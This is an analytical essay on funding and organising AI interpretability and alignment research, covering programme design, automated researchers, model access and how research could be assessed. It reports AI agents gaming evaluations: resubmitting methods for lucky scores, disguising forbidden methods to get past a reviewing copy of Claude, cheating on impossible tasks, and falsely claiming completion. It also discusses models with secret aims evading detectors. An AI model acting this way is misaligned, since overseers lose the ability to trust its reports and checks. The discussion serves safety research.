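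Suppose a company scans a million conversations for deceit, and 100 of them are deceptive. The scan detects 90 per cent of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will catch 90 deceptive conversations and raise 9,999 false alarms, so more than 99 per cent of its warnings will be mistaken. The scan could still be useful if investigators could easily check each warning. Nobody has published comparable error rates for the lens.

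The lens may also miss some faults entirely. It lists only single words from the model's vocabulary, so a concept without a one-word name may appear in pieces or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues found that routine tasks, such as continuing a text in the right language, hardly depend on the activity the lens reveals. They acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might become just as automatic.

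The same team has already used its findings to change how a model behaves. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever somebody interrupted its work and asked for them. Its dishonesty score on a set of tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it during the tests. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the lens. When the researchers removed the patterns corresponding to those words, the score rose to 0.22, which showed that the patterns had affected the model's behaviour. But a developer who trains a model this way should be cautious about treating the same words as independent evidence of honesty, for the reason Amodei gave for keeping the scan separate from training.

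### Full understanding or useful tools

Nanda once hoped that researchers could reverse-engineer a model completely, but in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin (2025) he said that "this idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out" (quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). He thinks models are too messy for interpretability to provide the robust guarantees that some people want. He would settle for picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and using other safety methods to fill the gaps.

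His team at Google DeepMind has changed its work accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team chooses problems that matter directly for the safety of AGI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for those problems and can be tested on today's models. For example, a team that wants to detect deceit in future systems might start by detecting a known kind of lie in a current one. It should try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, and develop new ones only if these fail.

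An interpretability researcher at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The main argument is that a safety method may stop working without warning if nobody knows why it works. Researchers who do know have a better chance of predicting whether it will still work on a very different kind of model.

The OpenAI researcher also thinks the field can measure its progress. Researchers who claim to have found the circuit for some behaviour can switch off everything else in the model and see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, one circuit for a simple behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads, units with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels. OpenAI has since found circuits of only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity.

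To get such simple circuits, OpenAI trained models with far fewer connections than usual. The OpenAI researcher hopes this will lead to a fully understandable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, and that studying it would help with GPT-2. The approach could produce excellent science, but it starts many years behind the frontier. The researcher admits that every existing method scores zero on the field's strictest tests, and that complete understanding may be impossible.

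A critic who commented on the post doubts that it is a coherent goal, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would also require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. This is difficult in practice because when researchers switch off a part that seems essential, other parts may take over its work, making the first part look unimportant.

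Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) make a broader case against searching for detailed mechanisms. They argue that AI models, like other complex systems, may have no mechanistic explanation short enough for people to grasp, and that researchers should start with larger patterns of activity. The OpenAI circuits are some evidence against the first claim, because they are short explanations that pass demanding tests, but so far they cover only simple behaviour in specially trained models. Starting with larger patterns also has a weakness, because a researcher who looks for the pattern that corresponds to "deception" has to choose the concept and the examples in advance, and may miss a fault that fits neither.

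Supporters of full understanding also object to Nanda's approach because partial tools become unreliable once developers use them to train or select models, as Amodei warned. One supporter argues that deeper understanding would let developers trace a bad signal to its cause and correct it there, which might be harder for the model to get around. Nanda would presumably reply that this advantage would help little if the understanding came too late.

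The two sides differ partly because they have different deadlines in mind. A supporter of ambitious interpretability wrote that "promising" research should mean research that could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. That timescale might fit Amodei's forecast of five to ten years, but not Anthropic's 2027 goal. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another critic doubts that anyone can plan the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before they had developed them. A requirement that research produce benefits within ten years might have excluded their work.

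A programme could fund both kinds of work, as AI companies collectively already do. Even the critic who considers full understanding unattainable wants some ambitious projects to continue. But somebody would have to divide the budget, and the two sides disagree about how to measure success. Google DeepMind's team judges a tool by whether it helps with a practical task, while the OpenAI researcher judges an explanation by how much of a computation it accounts for. A director who closed one side's projects for failing the other side's test could provoke a revolt like the one that damaged the Human Brain Project.

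### Which work could many teams share?

Much of the research agenda that Sharkey and colleagues set out could use more money right away. For each main research problem in the agenda, the table shows what a larger budget could buy and what would still be missing.

| Problem | What money could buy now | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling features | Computing time for AI systems that write and check labels | Confidence that these are the right parts to label |
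| Testing methods | Hundreds of models whose workings or faults are known in advance | Evidence that success carries over to natural faults |
| Checking published claims | Teams paid to repeat experiments and look for errors | Little; this is mostly labour |
| Comparing with simpler methods | Large trials on realistic tasks | Agreement on which tasks matter |
| Standard models for study | Open models with full training data, each trained several times | Agreement on which models to adopt |
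| Models designed to be understandable | Many expensive training runs | A design that performs as well as ordinary models |
| Dividing a model correctly | Small teams of theorists | A clear definition of a feature |
| Explaining the weights | Some experiments on small models | A method that describes the computation itself |

Tests with known answers are especially easy to divide among teams. A researcher can write a simple program, such as one that sorts a list, and convert it directly into the weights of a small network. Other teams then try to recover the program from the weights, and the researcher can check their answers against the original instead of judging how plausible they sound. A hundred teams could each build such tests for different kinds of program. Ordinary training may produce much messier networks, so the research programme would also need tests in which researchers plant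 faults in realistic models.

Replication would be a good use of public money because researchers otherwise have little reason to do it. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that later work showed some convincing explanations to be wrong. The OpenAI researcher sees a similar problem with incentives, since applying a stricter test takes more work and may produce a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. A programme could pay for such work whether or not it led to an exciting paper.

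Labelling would be cheap if AI systems did it. At one cent per feature, a billion labels would cost $10 million. But if sparse autoencoders divide models in the wrong way, most of the labels will be useless. A government that ordered the full catalogue today would risk repeating the mistake of Strategic Computing, which tried to scale up a method that did not yet work.

The deeper problems need new ideas, so nobody can divide them up as neatly. Researchers still have no satisfactory definition of a feature. Features for related concepts, such as the months of the year, seem to form meaningful shapes, which a list of separate features leaves out. Sparse autoencoders describe a model's activity but not the weights that produce it, and getting from one to the other takes a lot more work. A larger budget could pay more theorists to work on these problems, but a director couldn't set a date for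 solving them.

Designing models to be easier to understand is an intermediate case. Hammond wanted the government to pay for models that perform worse but are easier to interpret, and many teams could try different designs in parallel. Most attempts so far have performed worse than ordinary models, and the mixing of concepts has often returned in another form. Money could speed up the search, but there may be no such design that companies would want to use.

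Many researchers could work in parallel on testing and tool-building for interpretability, which gives the field what Levin and Maas call a large "surface area". But its central problem may not yet have reached what they call the "runway", the stage at which there is a clear roadmap and a large, well-funded effort could greatly speed up progress. A programme could sensibly begin with the tests, since they would show which methods deserve larger sums.

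### A shared roadmap

In the forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, van Merwijk imagined an emergency project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. He argued that even with that much money, the project would fail unless its scientists and managers shared an understanding of the danger and had a fairly small set of concepts and tools that provided a broad roadmap for building safe AGI.

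He thought neither condition held at the time. He believed that even 40 highly motivated, well-funded leading scientists would probably not solve the problem within a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide among people. He therefore recommended two kinds of research to prepare for such a project. One would make the danger clearer and more specific, so that the scientists agreed on what they were trying to solve. The other would narrow the possible approaches until a large team could develop one quickly.

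Van Merwijk's first condition is closer to being met now that more than a thousand employees of AI companies have publicly warned about losing control of AI. But agreeing that there is a danger is a weaker form of agreement than agreeing on its cause. His second condition was meant for a project to build safe AGI. Inspecting models is a much smaller task, so an interpretability programme could manage with a more modest roadmap. It would still need a definition of a successful inspection, and Nanda and the OpenAI researcher would give different ones.

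One reader of the post compared this with the state of bomb theory in 1942. To estimate how long a uranium bomb would take, physicists mainly needed to know how much uranium-235 it required and how quickly they could produce it. If a bomb needed 60 kilograms and the plants could produce 30 a year, it would take two years. Early estimates of the amount required varied tenfold, which implied anything from one year to ten, but physicists knew which experiments would determine it. Interpretability researchers can't yet make a similar calculation. If they knew how many features a model contained and how quickly they could label them, they could calculate when they would finish the catalogue, but they still wouldn't know whether it would expose a model that was deceiving them.

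## Who would do the research, and how much could AI systems do?

Money for AI safety is growing much faster than the number of people who can use it. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and the training of researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives an expected total of more than $1 billion for 2026. That would be a sixfold increase in two years, while the number of technical safety researchers has doubled about every three years. The 2026 total also exceeds the $614 million estimated for the main safety programmes, so that estimate was too low, at least for money promised. Even $1 billion is less than 3 per cent of the $36 billion that research computing might cost the industry, but Coefficient Giving already sees "more promising projects than there are people to work on them".

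### Do more researchers mean faster progress?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has described trying to get alignment researchers to "stack". He wanted several people who could each lead research to work in the same direction, so that they would finish much sooner. He tried a few ways, and none worked.

Adding researchers may not speed up alignment research proportionally, because people who can lead it usually have their own ideas about what the problem is. If four of them each pursue an idea that takes eight years, the first result still arrives after eight years, rather than the two it would take if they divided the work on one idea perfectly.

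Few complex projects scale perfectly, so Soares's experience may be weak evidence about alignment in particular. A manager who quadruples a software team may be pleased if the work takes half as long, which corresponds to λ = 0.5 in the formula for diminishing returns. Good researchers are also not necessarily good managers, and a professional manager might have succeeded where Soares failed.

Pursuing separate ideas also helps when nobody knows which one will work. If five independent approaches each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten approaches it is 65 per cent. Hiring more people to try more approaches therefore makes success more likely, even if it doesn't come any sooner.

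Another reply is that most of the work on a large project is ordinary engineering, which is much easier to share. Los Alamos needed famous physicists, but most of the wartime project's workers built and ran factories. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) called engineering one of the major bottlenecks in interpretability research. The company's interpretability team then had 18 members and wanted at least five more senior engineers.

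One of their problems was shuffling data. A sparse autoencoder can learn false patterns from the order of its training data, so researchers have to shuffle their recordings of a model's activity before training on them. Anthropic's team had 100 terabytes of recordings, too much for one machine's memory. At first, every machine read all the data and kept its own share, which took days. The engineers then gave each machine one part of the data to split at random into 100 piles, and repeated this until every pile fitted into memory. Each round makes the piles 100 times smaller, so three rounds are enough for up to 1,000 terabytes.

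A good engineer who knew nothing about alignment could have helped with this. But Anthropic invested in such systems only after small experiments made the method look promising, and more engineers could not have settled whether sparse autoencoders divide a model into the right parts. AI coding agents have also improved rapidly since late 2025, so a shortage of engineers is probably less of a bottleneck than it was in 2024.

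### Paying for the best mathematicians

If new ideas are the bottleneck, a funder could try to hire people who are exceptionally good at having them. One proposal is to offer Terence Tao, one of the most celebrated living mathematicians, $10 million to work on alignment. A hundred such offers would cost $1 billion, a small part of a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Money may not persuade academics to join. Some have reportedly refused salaries above $500,000, perhaps because they care more about their standing among colleagues and their freedom to choose problems. Those who accept might produce excellent mathematics that has little to do with AI. People who understand alignment would have to judge the work, and they are already short of time. A funder can avoid this difficulty only where the problem has a clear test of success, such as a precise conjecture to prove.

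Coefficient Giving is trying a cheaper version. It gave an initial $10 million to help Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Mathematicians may respond better to an invitation from a colleague they respect than to a large sum of money from someone they don't know, but the institute is too new to show whether they do.

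### Resolution

The largest recent attempt to use funding to increase the number of alignment researchers is Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch under the nonprofit's original name, Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Daniel Murfet, the head of research at Timaeus, had earlier given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment.

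In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Elon Musk's donations to OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit were about a quarter as large (Pirate Wires, 2026). Of the grant, $108 million is committed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The grant works out to between $1.35 million and $4 million per full-time position, depending on how many people it hires and whether it receives the conditional money.

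Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want stronger grounds for trusting it than tests can provide. They plan to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, knowing that all of them could fail. Interpretability is a small part of their plan, mostly in the form of theoretical work on what models have learned.

Resolution gives several reasons for putting this work into one large organisation. The most interesting is that a partial success in one field may fill a gap in another. For example, in a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Theorists might show that honest arguments win if both systems play perfectly, but that result is useless if ordinary training never produces such play. Researchers who study how networks learn could work out whether it does. In one building, the two groups could talk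 every day. If they instead shared results only every six months and superintelligence were three years away, they would have six exchanges.

The other reasons are more practical. A large organisation can pay for engineers and computer security that a small one can't afford, and good security may be a condition for using the newest models. Donors also find it easier to give a large sum to one organisation than to ten.

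This partly answers Soares. Resolution doesn't expect its leading researchers to adopt a single idea, but it hopes each researcher's ideas will help the others. It plans a federated structure with a handful of research directors who report to Irving, choose their own staff and largely set their own direction. That should preserve the independence of small teams, but it could also recreate the barriers between them, because directors who are free to pursue their own theories have no obligation to work on a colleague's problem.

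In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, Van Merwijk doubted that even 40 leading scientists could solve alignment in a few years. Resolution's founders are betting that AI systems will change this.

They also admit that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new organisations is limiting how much funders can spend, and that recruiting the same people may make the shortage worse. Filling 40 to 80 posts entirely from the field would take 7 to 13 per cent of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers working in 2025. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so others will have to train the next generation. A national programme that needed thousands of researchers would have to pay for this training itself, starting years before it produced results.

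### Could a government keep such a team?

Resolution's founding weakens the case for having a government run the research. Britain had managed to recruit a chief scientist who had worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, and had built an alignment team around him. Less than a year after the Alignment Project launched, he and several members of his team left to start Resolution, which is based mainly in California.

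The founders say they didn't join an AI company because they might need to warn the public that alignment is failing, which is easier from outside, and because they think the companies' safety research has narrowed to too few approaches. They don't explain why they left the government. Pay may have been a factor, since Resolution promises salaries well above those of universities and nonprofits, though without the shares that AI companies offer. Speed may have been another, since Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. But one unexplained departure doesn't show that governments in general can't keep such people.

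It does show that a government programme would have to compete with private donors as well as companies. Higher pay and quicker decisions would help, if civil service rules allowed them. The government could also fund independent organisations and keep only enough experts to choose between them. It would depend less on employing the best researchers, but would lose much of the central direction that defines a crash programme. Even a fund needs experienced staff. The departures may have had nothing to do with the institute's reluctance to repeat the Alignment Project, but losing people who had run the first round can't have made a second one easier.

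### What an automated researcher can do

Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work, could make the shortage of people matter less. The best evidence so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, giving in to users who insist on something false, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Chen and Kirchner work with Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models can do such research.

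For each fault, the experiment went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five other agents each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A separate copy of Claude checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one powerful chip.
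5. An evaluator scored the new model on three to five safety tests and checked that it hadn't become much worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
6. The agents saw one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method had closed:

c = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

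If a model resisted false claims 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards, c would be 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root. A method that scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on three tests would have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving on two tests and ignoring the third.

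For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test that was hidden from the agents. The methods that Chen and colleagues then tried on models up to 4.7 times as large still worked.

They also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the participants received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, compared with $1,200 for one person working for eight hours.

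The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault. The best of 150 scores is also partly luck. If all 150 methods had a true score of 20 per cent, and random errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest measured score would be about 28 per cent. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost ability, so the agents had very little to beat. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and resources, might also have done better.

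Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but all the agents had read the same published research, which is a form of human guidance. Of the agents' methods for correcting the tendency to give in to users, 98 per cent built on one known approach. In a single trial without the literature survey, the agents closed 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29. The agents developed existing ideas very well, but interpretability also needs new ones, such as a satisfactory definition of a feature.

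A smaller experiment came closer to the work of a frontier developer. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet had used the audit to guide its work, so the score doesn't show that the early version was nearly as well aligned overall as the released model.

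Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of the tests in their training data, or disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported as its best. The count includes only cheating that another copy of Claude detected, and Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

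### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Researchers already knew about all ten faults and had ways to measure them. The study tested training methods rather than interpretability, which is meant partly for faults that nobody has thought to test for, so an agent would have no score to improve.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating tasks that have no clear standard of success, and on which human judgement is unreliable, could be dangerous even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much stronger one. If people train agents by rewarding research that looks right to them, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Irving co-authored the paper a month before he launched an organisation that depends on automation.

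Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers won't look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Some dishonesty is already easy to measure. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch these cases because they know the tasks are impossible, but they would have much more trouble catching a subtle error in research whose answer nobody knows.

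Individually good results can still lead to a wrong conclusion if they depend on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose a model has secret aims, and each of ten experiments has a 50 per cent chance of missing them. If the experiments are independent, all ten will miss the aims about once in a thousand times. But if they share an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and all fail when it is wrong, the chance that all ten miss the aims is just over 10 per cent, about a hundred times higher. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same weights and training.

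Human research has these problems too, and Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment comparing it with AI research. Scientists usually correct mistakes when later results contradict them, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment is different because a company might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. Their argument is most convincing when a company uses an assessment to decide whether to release a system. It is weaker for research such as explaining how a small model does arithmetic, where researchers can safely correct a mistake later.

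Resolution hopes theory will help separate real progress from apparent progress. An agent's claim would have to survive both a mathematical argument and an experiment. The founders want the experiment as well because a proof can rule out errors in the reasoning, but not a false assumption about how real models behave. They say they aren't confident that automation will work in time.

### Paying for compute and checking the results

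Automation would change what a research budget is spent on. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from successful automation, which requires a great deal of AI-generated text and code. If automation works, it is prepared to raise at least ten times its original target of $100–150 million, or at least $1 billion. A programme could spend that much long before it found a thousand suitable researchers.

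The table compares two ways of spending $100 million a year. It assumes that a researcher costs $400,000 a year and an hour of an agent's work costs $40, ten times the figure in the August study, to allow for chips and other expenses. In that study, five agents produced about 150 methods in at most 48 hours, so each method took up to 1.6 agent-hours. The last two rows assume that each researcher only checks methods, at five a day for 220 days a year.

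| | Mostly researchers | Mostly AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $80 million for 200 people | $20 million for 50 people |
| Compute | $20 million | $80 million |
| Hours of agents' work | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Methods the agents produce | About 310,000 | 1.25 million |
| Methods the researchers can check | 220,000 | 55,000 |
| Share checked | About 70 per cent | About 4 per cent |

When a reliable test can rank methods, people only need to read the top few. But researchers can't rank a million explanations of what a model computes this way unless they already know the right answers. They could ask an AI system to choose the most important explanations, but then people would have to trust its choice.

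Checking also limits speed. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of experiments and two weeks for people to check the results. Making the experiments 100 times faster would cut the total from ten weeks to just over two, and even instant experiments would make the project only five times as fast. On Amodei's forecasts, interpretability research would need to go three to seven times as fast to meet a 2027 deadline. To go seven times as fast, checking would have to take less than 15 per cent of the original project time, however many agents the programme ran.

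Automation may therefore leave a programme even more dependent on a few experienced researchers, because only they can judge work that has no reliable test. Funding more models with planted faults can help them indirectly. Reviewers also need to be tested, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest telling one agent to hide errors in a body of research and asking a team of people and agents to find them. If the team finds only six in ten, the programme should be cautious about trusting its conclusions. Agents' unintentional errors may be harder to find than the ones they plant.

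## Could a public programme get access to the models and keep to its purpose?

A public programme would need models to study, and private companies own the most capable ones. It would also have to tell useful research from useless research, keep its funding after politicians had moved on to other issues, and avoid turning into a project to build stronger AI.

### Getting inside a closed model

Companies already let government testers try some models before release. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to do this with the American institute now called CAISI. Such agreements need no new law, but the company decides how much the testers see. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test new models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that several of them had not given Britain's institute pre-release access. Testers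 also mostly send a model questions, which is not enough for interpretability research.

A government could instead compel companies to cooperate. The Defense Production Act, an American law from 1950, allows the president to make companies accept contracts "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the president might use it to take over so much computing power that nobody could train a frontier model outside a government project. But it adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. President Biden used the same law in 2023 to order companies to report very large training runs. His order did not require any particular test, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

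A law written to give researchers access would be more secure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But scientists need more freedom than an auditor checking a company's safeguards, because they must be able to run experiments that nobody planned. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a better model for research because it gives officially vetted researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks. A similar law for AI could require developers to run approved experiments on their own secure systems, which Bau and colleagues proposed as a voluntary standard. The company would keep its weights, but a public body would decide which researchers qualified.

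Even a good law can't make a company help researchers willingly. Suppose a researcher finds a suspicious pattern of activity inside a model and wants to know which training data produced it. The company's engineers could perhaps tell her in an afternoon, but without their help she might never find out.

Anyone can study models with public weights without asking the developer's permission, and others can repeat the work. A developer also can't take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But the strongest closed models are more capable, and a lie detector that works on an open model may fail on them. A programme could develop its methods on open models and use its limited time inside the companies to check whether those methods still work on the closed models.

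The newest option is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with the same access as a company's own staff. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, when Amodei proposed it for the whole industry, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Someone working inside a company can notice problems that it never asked anyone to test for. American regulators already keep examiners inside the largest banks year-round, but those examiners have a legal right to see the banks' records, whereas an AI company can break its promise and remove its evaluators. Evaluators may also grow too close to the people they are checking, or hope to work for them. Bank regulators rotate their examiners partly for this reason.

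| Route | What researchers can study | Who can end the access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreement | Closed models, mostly by asking questions | The company | The company chooses what to show |
| Legal right of access | Closed models, including their internals if the law covers them | Lawmakers or courts | Slow to pass, and companies may do only the minimum |
| Open models | Everything in the published weights | Nobody | Weaker than the best closed models |
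| Embedded evaluators | Closed models, with the same access as employees | The company, unless a law protects them | Few people, who may lose their independence |

The most promising arrangement combines these routes. A law would guarantee access, a few of the programme's researchers would work inside each company alongside the evaluators, and everyone else would use open models or send experiments to run on the companies' systems. Until such a law passes, the September promises are the best starting point, because they cover the newest models and don't require Congress to act.

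### Secure access and open science

Any secure arrangement makes it harder for other scientists to check the work. Suppose a researcher inside a company reports that a pattern of activity in a model reveals 80 per cent of its lies. Another group can test this claim only with the same model and internal measurements. The company may refuse to share them because it fears theft or exposing the model's design. Publishing the detector in full could also help someone train a model to evade it.

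Statistical agencies have a partial solution. American economists who need confidential census records work in secure rooms, and officials check their results before release. Other approved economists can request the same records and repeat the analysis. AI companies retire their models, so a programme would have to require them to keep every model it had studied available for several years. Storing a large model is cheap, since it fits on a few ordinary disks, but somebody would have to pay for the chips to run it again.

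The programme would also need firm rules on publication. A company could have 60 days to remove specified technical secrets from a paper, with an outside referee to settle disputes. Without such limits, the company could suppress an embarrassing result by calling it confidential. A second team with a different employer could repeat the most important experiments under the same restricted access, and the public version of the paper could demonstrate the method on an open model. Outsiders would still have to trust the two teams about the closed model, but this is much better than trusting the company alone.

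Hammond's isolated data centres would make all this harder, because the research on the most dangerous models would also be the most secret.

### The pull towards building AI

A government that starts by studying AI may end up wanting the strongest AI for itself. In November 2024 the leading recommendation in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Under this plan, Congress would fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give them long-term contracts. The defence secretary would give AI equipment the highest priority rating in the military supply system, much as Groves obtained priority for scarce materials in 1942.

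Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang replied in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that China would lose whether such a project succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, the United States could dominate every other country, and if the Americans lost control of the system, China would suffer along with everyone else. China would therefore have good reason to stop the project, first by spying on it, then by sabotaging its training runs through cyberattacks, and in the last resort by attacking its data centres. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage deters a race only if each side can see how far the other has got and knows what would provoke an attack, and neither condition is certain to hold.

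A project that only studied existing models would worry China much less, provided Chinese officials believed that was all it did. Limiting the number of chips it had could help convince them. Suppose training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips three months. A programme with 5,000 chips could run a vast number of interpretability experiments, but it would need five years to train that model, which would be out of date long before then. The limit would also make it harder for the programme's own managers to change its purpose.

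The signal would be weaker if AI agents did most of the research, because the agents need many more chips and could use them to look for better training methods as easily as for hidden faults.

A rival might fear even a project that trained no models. If fear of losing control helps keep both countries from building a superintelligence, a country that learned to control one would be more willing to build it. Missile defence caused a similar worry during the Cold War, because a country that could stop its enemy's missiles might be more willing to fire its own. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences. Publishing the methods for inspecting and controlling AI would reduce the rival's fear, since both countries could then use them. The programme should leave the models' weights with the companies. A single building that held every frontier model and a list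 of each one's weaknesses would be an obvious target for spies.

Pressure to change course would also come from inside the government. A director who has to defend a budget to Congress every year will find it much easier to present a more powerful model than a better explanation of an old one. Politicians can also redefine an agency's purpose. The American testing centre was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. Its name later dropped "safety" and now includes "innovation" and "super intelligence". The changes suggest which results the government wants, though they don't prove that the work has changed.

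*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes safeguards for a state project to build AGI, and several would also suit a research programme. Congress would set up a board of technical experts with binding authority over major decisions, including whether to train a new model. The people who estimated risks would work separately from those who managed them. Staff could object to a decision anonymously by having somebody else argue their case, and the project would have to resolve the objection, not just record it.

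For a programme that only studies models, Congress could add a simpler rule that bans it from training any model with more than a fixed amount of compute. The limit should be in a law because a new president can cancel an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's. The limit would rule out Hammond's early-warning experiments, but those have become hard to afford anyway.

### Who could tell good research from bad?

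Some alignment researchers would rather have no money than a sudden flood of public money. A government fund of $100 billion a year, for example, could pay 250,000 researchers $400,000 each, but only about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025. Most of the newcomers would probably have spent their careers on something else, and many would describe their existing work as safety research.

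The critics expect lasting damage because a field's typical members, rather than its best, set its standards. They review papers, train students and advise the government on what to fund. Suppose three randomly chosen researchers judge each proposal by majority vote. If 80 per cent of the field can recognise good work, about 90 per cent of panels will have at least two members who can. If newcomers reduce that share to 10 per cent, only about 3 per cent of panels will. The good researchers would still be there, but students and officials would have trouble finding them. Cancer research can survive a lot of weak work because clinical trials eventually show whether a drug helps patients, but alignment has no equivalent test.

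Other researchers think this is much too gloomy. Governments already fund many specialised subjects that no politician understands. One is pure mathematics, in which France has won about a fifth of all Fields Medals with almost entirely public funding. Machine learning is a huge field and still makes rapid progress. Private funders don't always examine a proposal's technical details either. These are good reasons to doubt that public money alone ruins a science. But mathematicians can check a proof, and machine learning researchers can measure whether a new model performs better, so these examples don't show what would happen in a field without such checks.

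Interpretability is somewhere in between. Researchers can test whether a method finds a fault that others have planted, as in Anthropic's auditing experiment. A public programme could run such tests routinely, with separate teams to plant the faults and to look for them. The teams looking for faults wouldn't know how many of the models were faulty or what kinds of fault to expect. A weak method would fail regardless of how its inventors described it or whom they knew on the review panel.

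Small tests can mislead, though. In a test on ten faulty models, a method that detects 60 per cent of faults has about a one in six chance of finding at least eight, and so looking as good as a method that detects 80 per cent. With 100 faulty models, the chance that it finds at least 80 is less than one in 10,000. The programme would therefore need a large set of test models.

Planted faults may also differ from natural ones, so the programme needs a second kind of test. Before a company releases a model, each team could give a referee a list of the faults it expects users to discover. Six months later, the referee would compare the predictions with what had happened. A team that had predicted the flattery ChatGPT showed in April 2025 would have earned a good deal of trust. This test would use real models and natural faults, though it wouldn't help with a fault that stays hidden for years.

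A programme could then use the test results to decide how fast to increase funding. Suppose it gives 40 teams $5 million each, tests their methods after two years, and gives the best eight another $50 million each, for a total of $600 million. Giving all 40 teams $55 million from the start would cost $2.2 billion, most of it for methods that would fail the test. Coefficient Giving's partly conditional grant to Resolution is a simple version of this approach.

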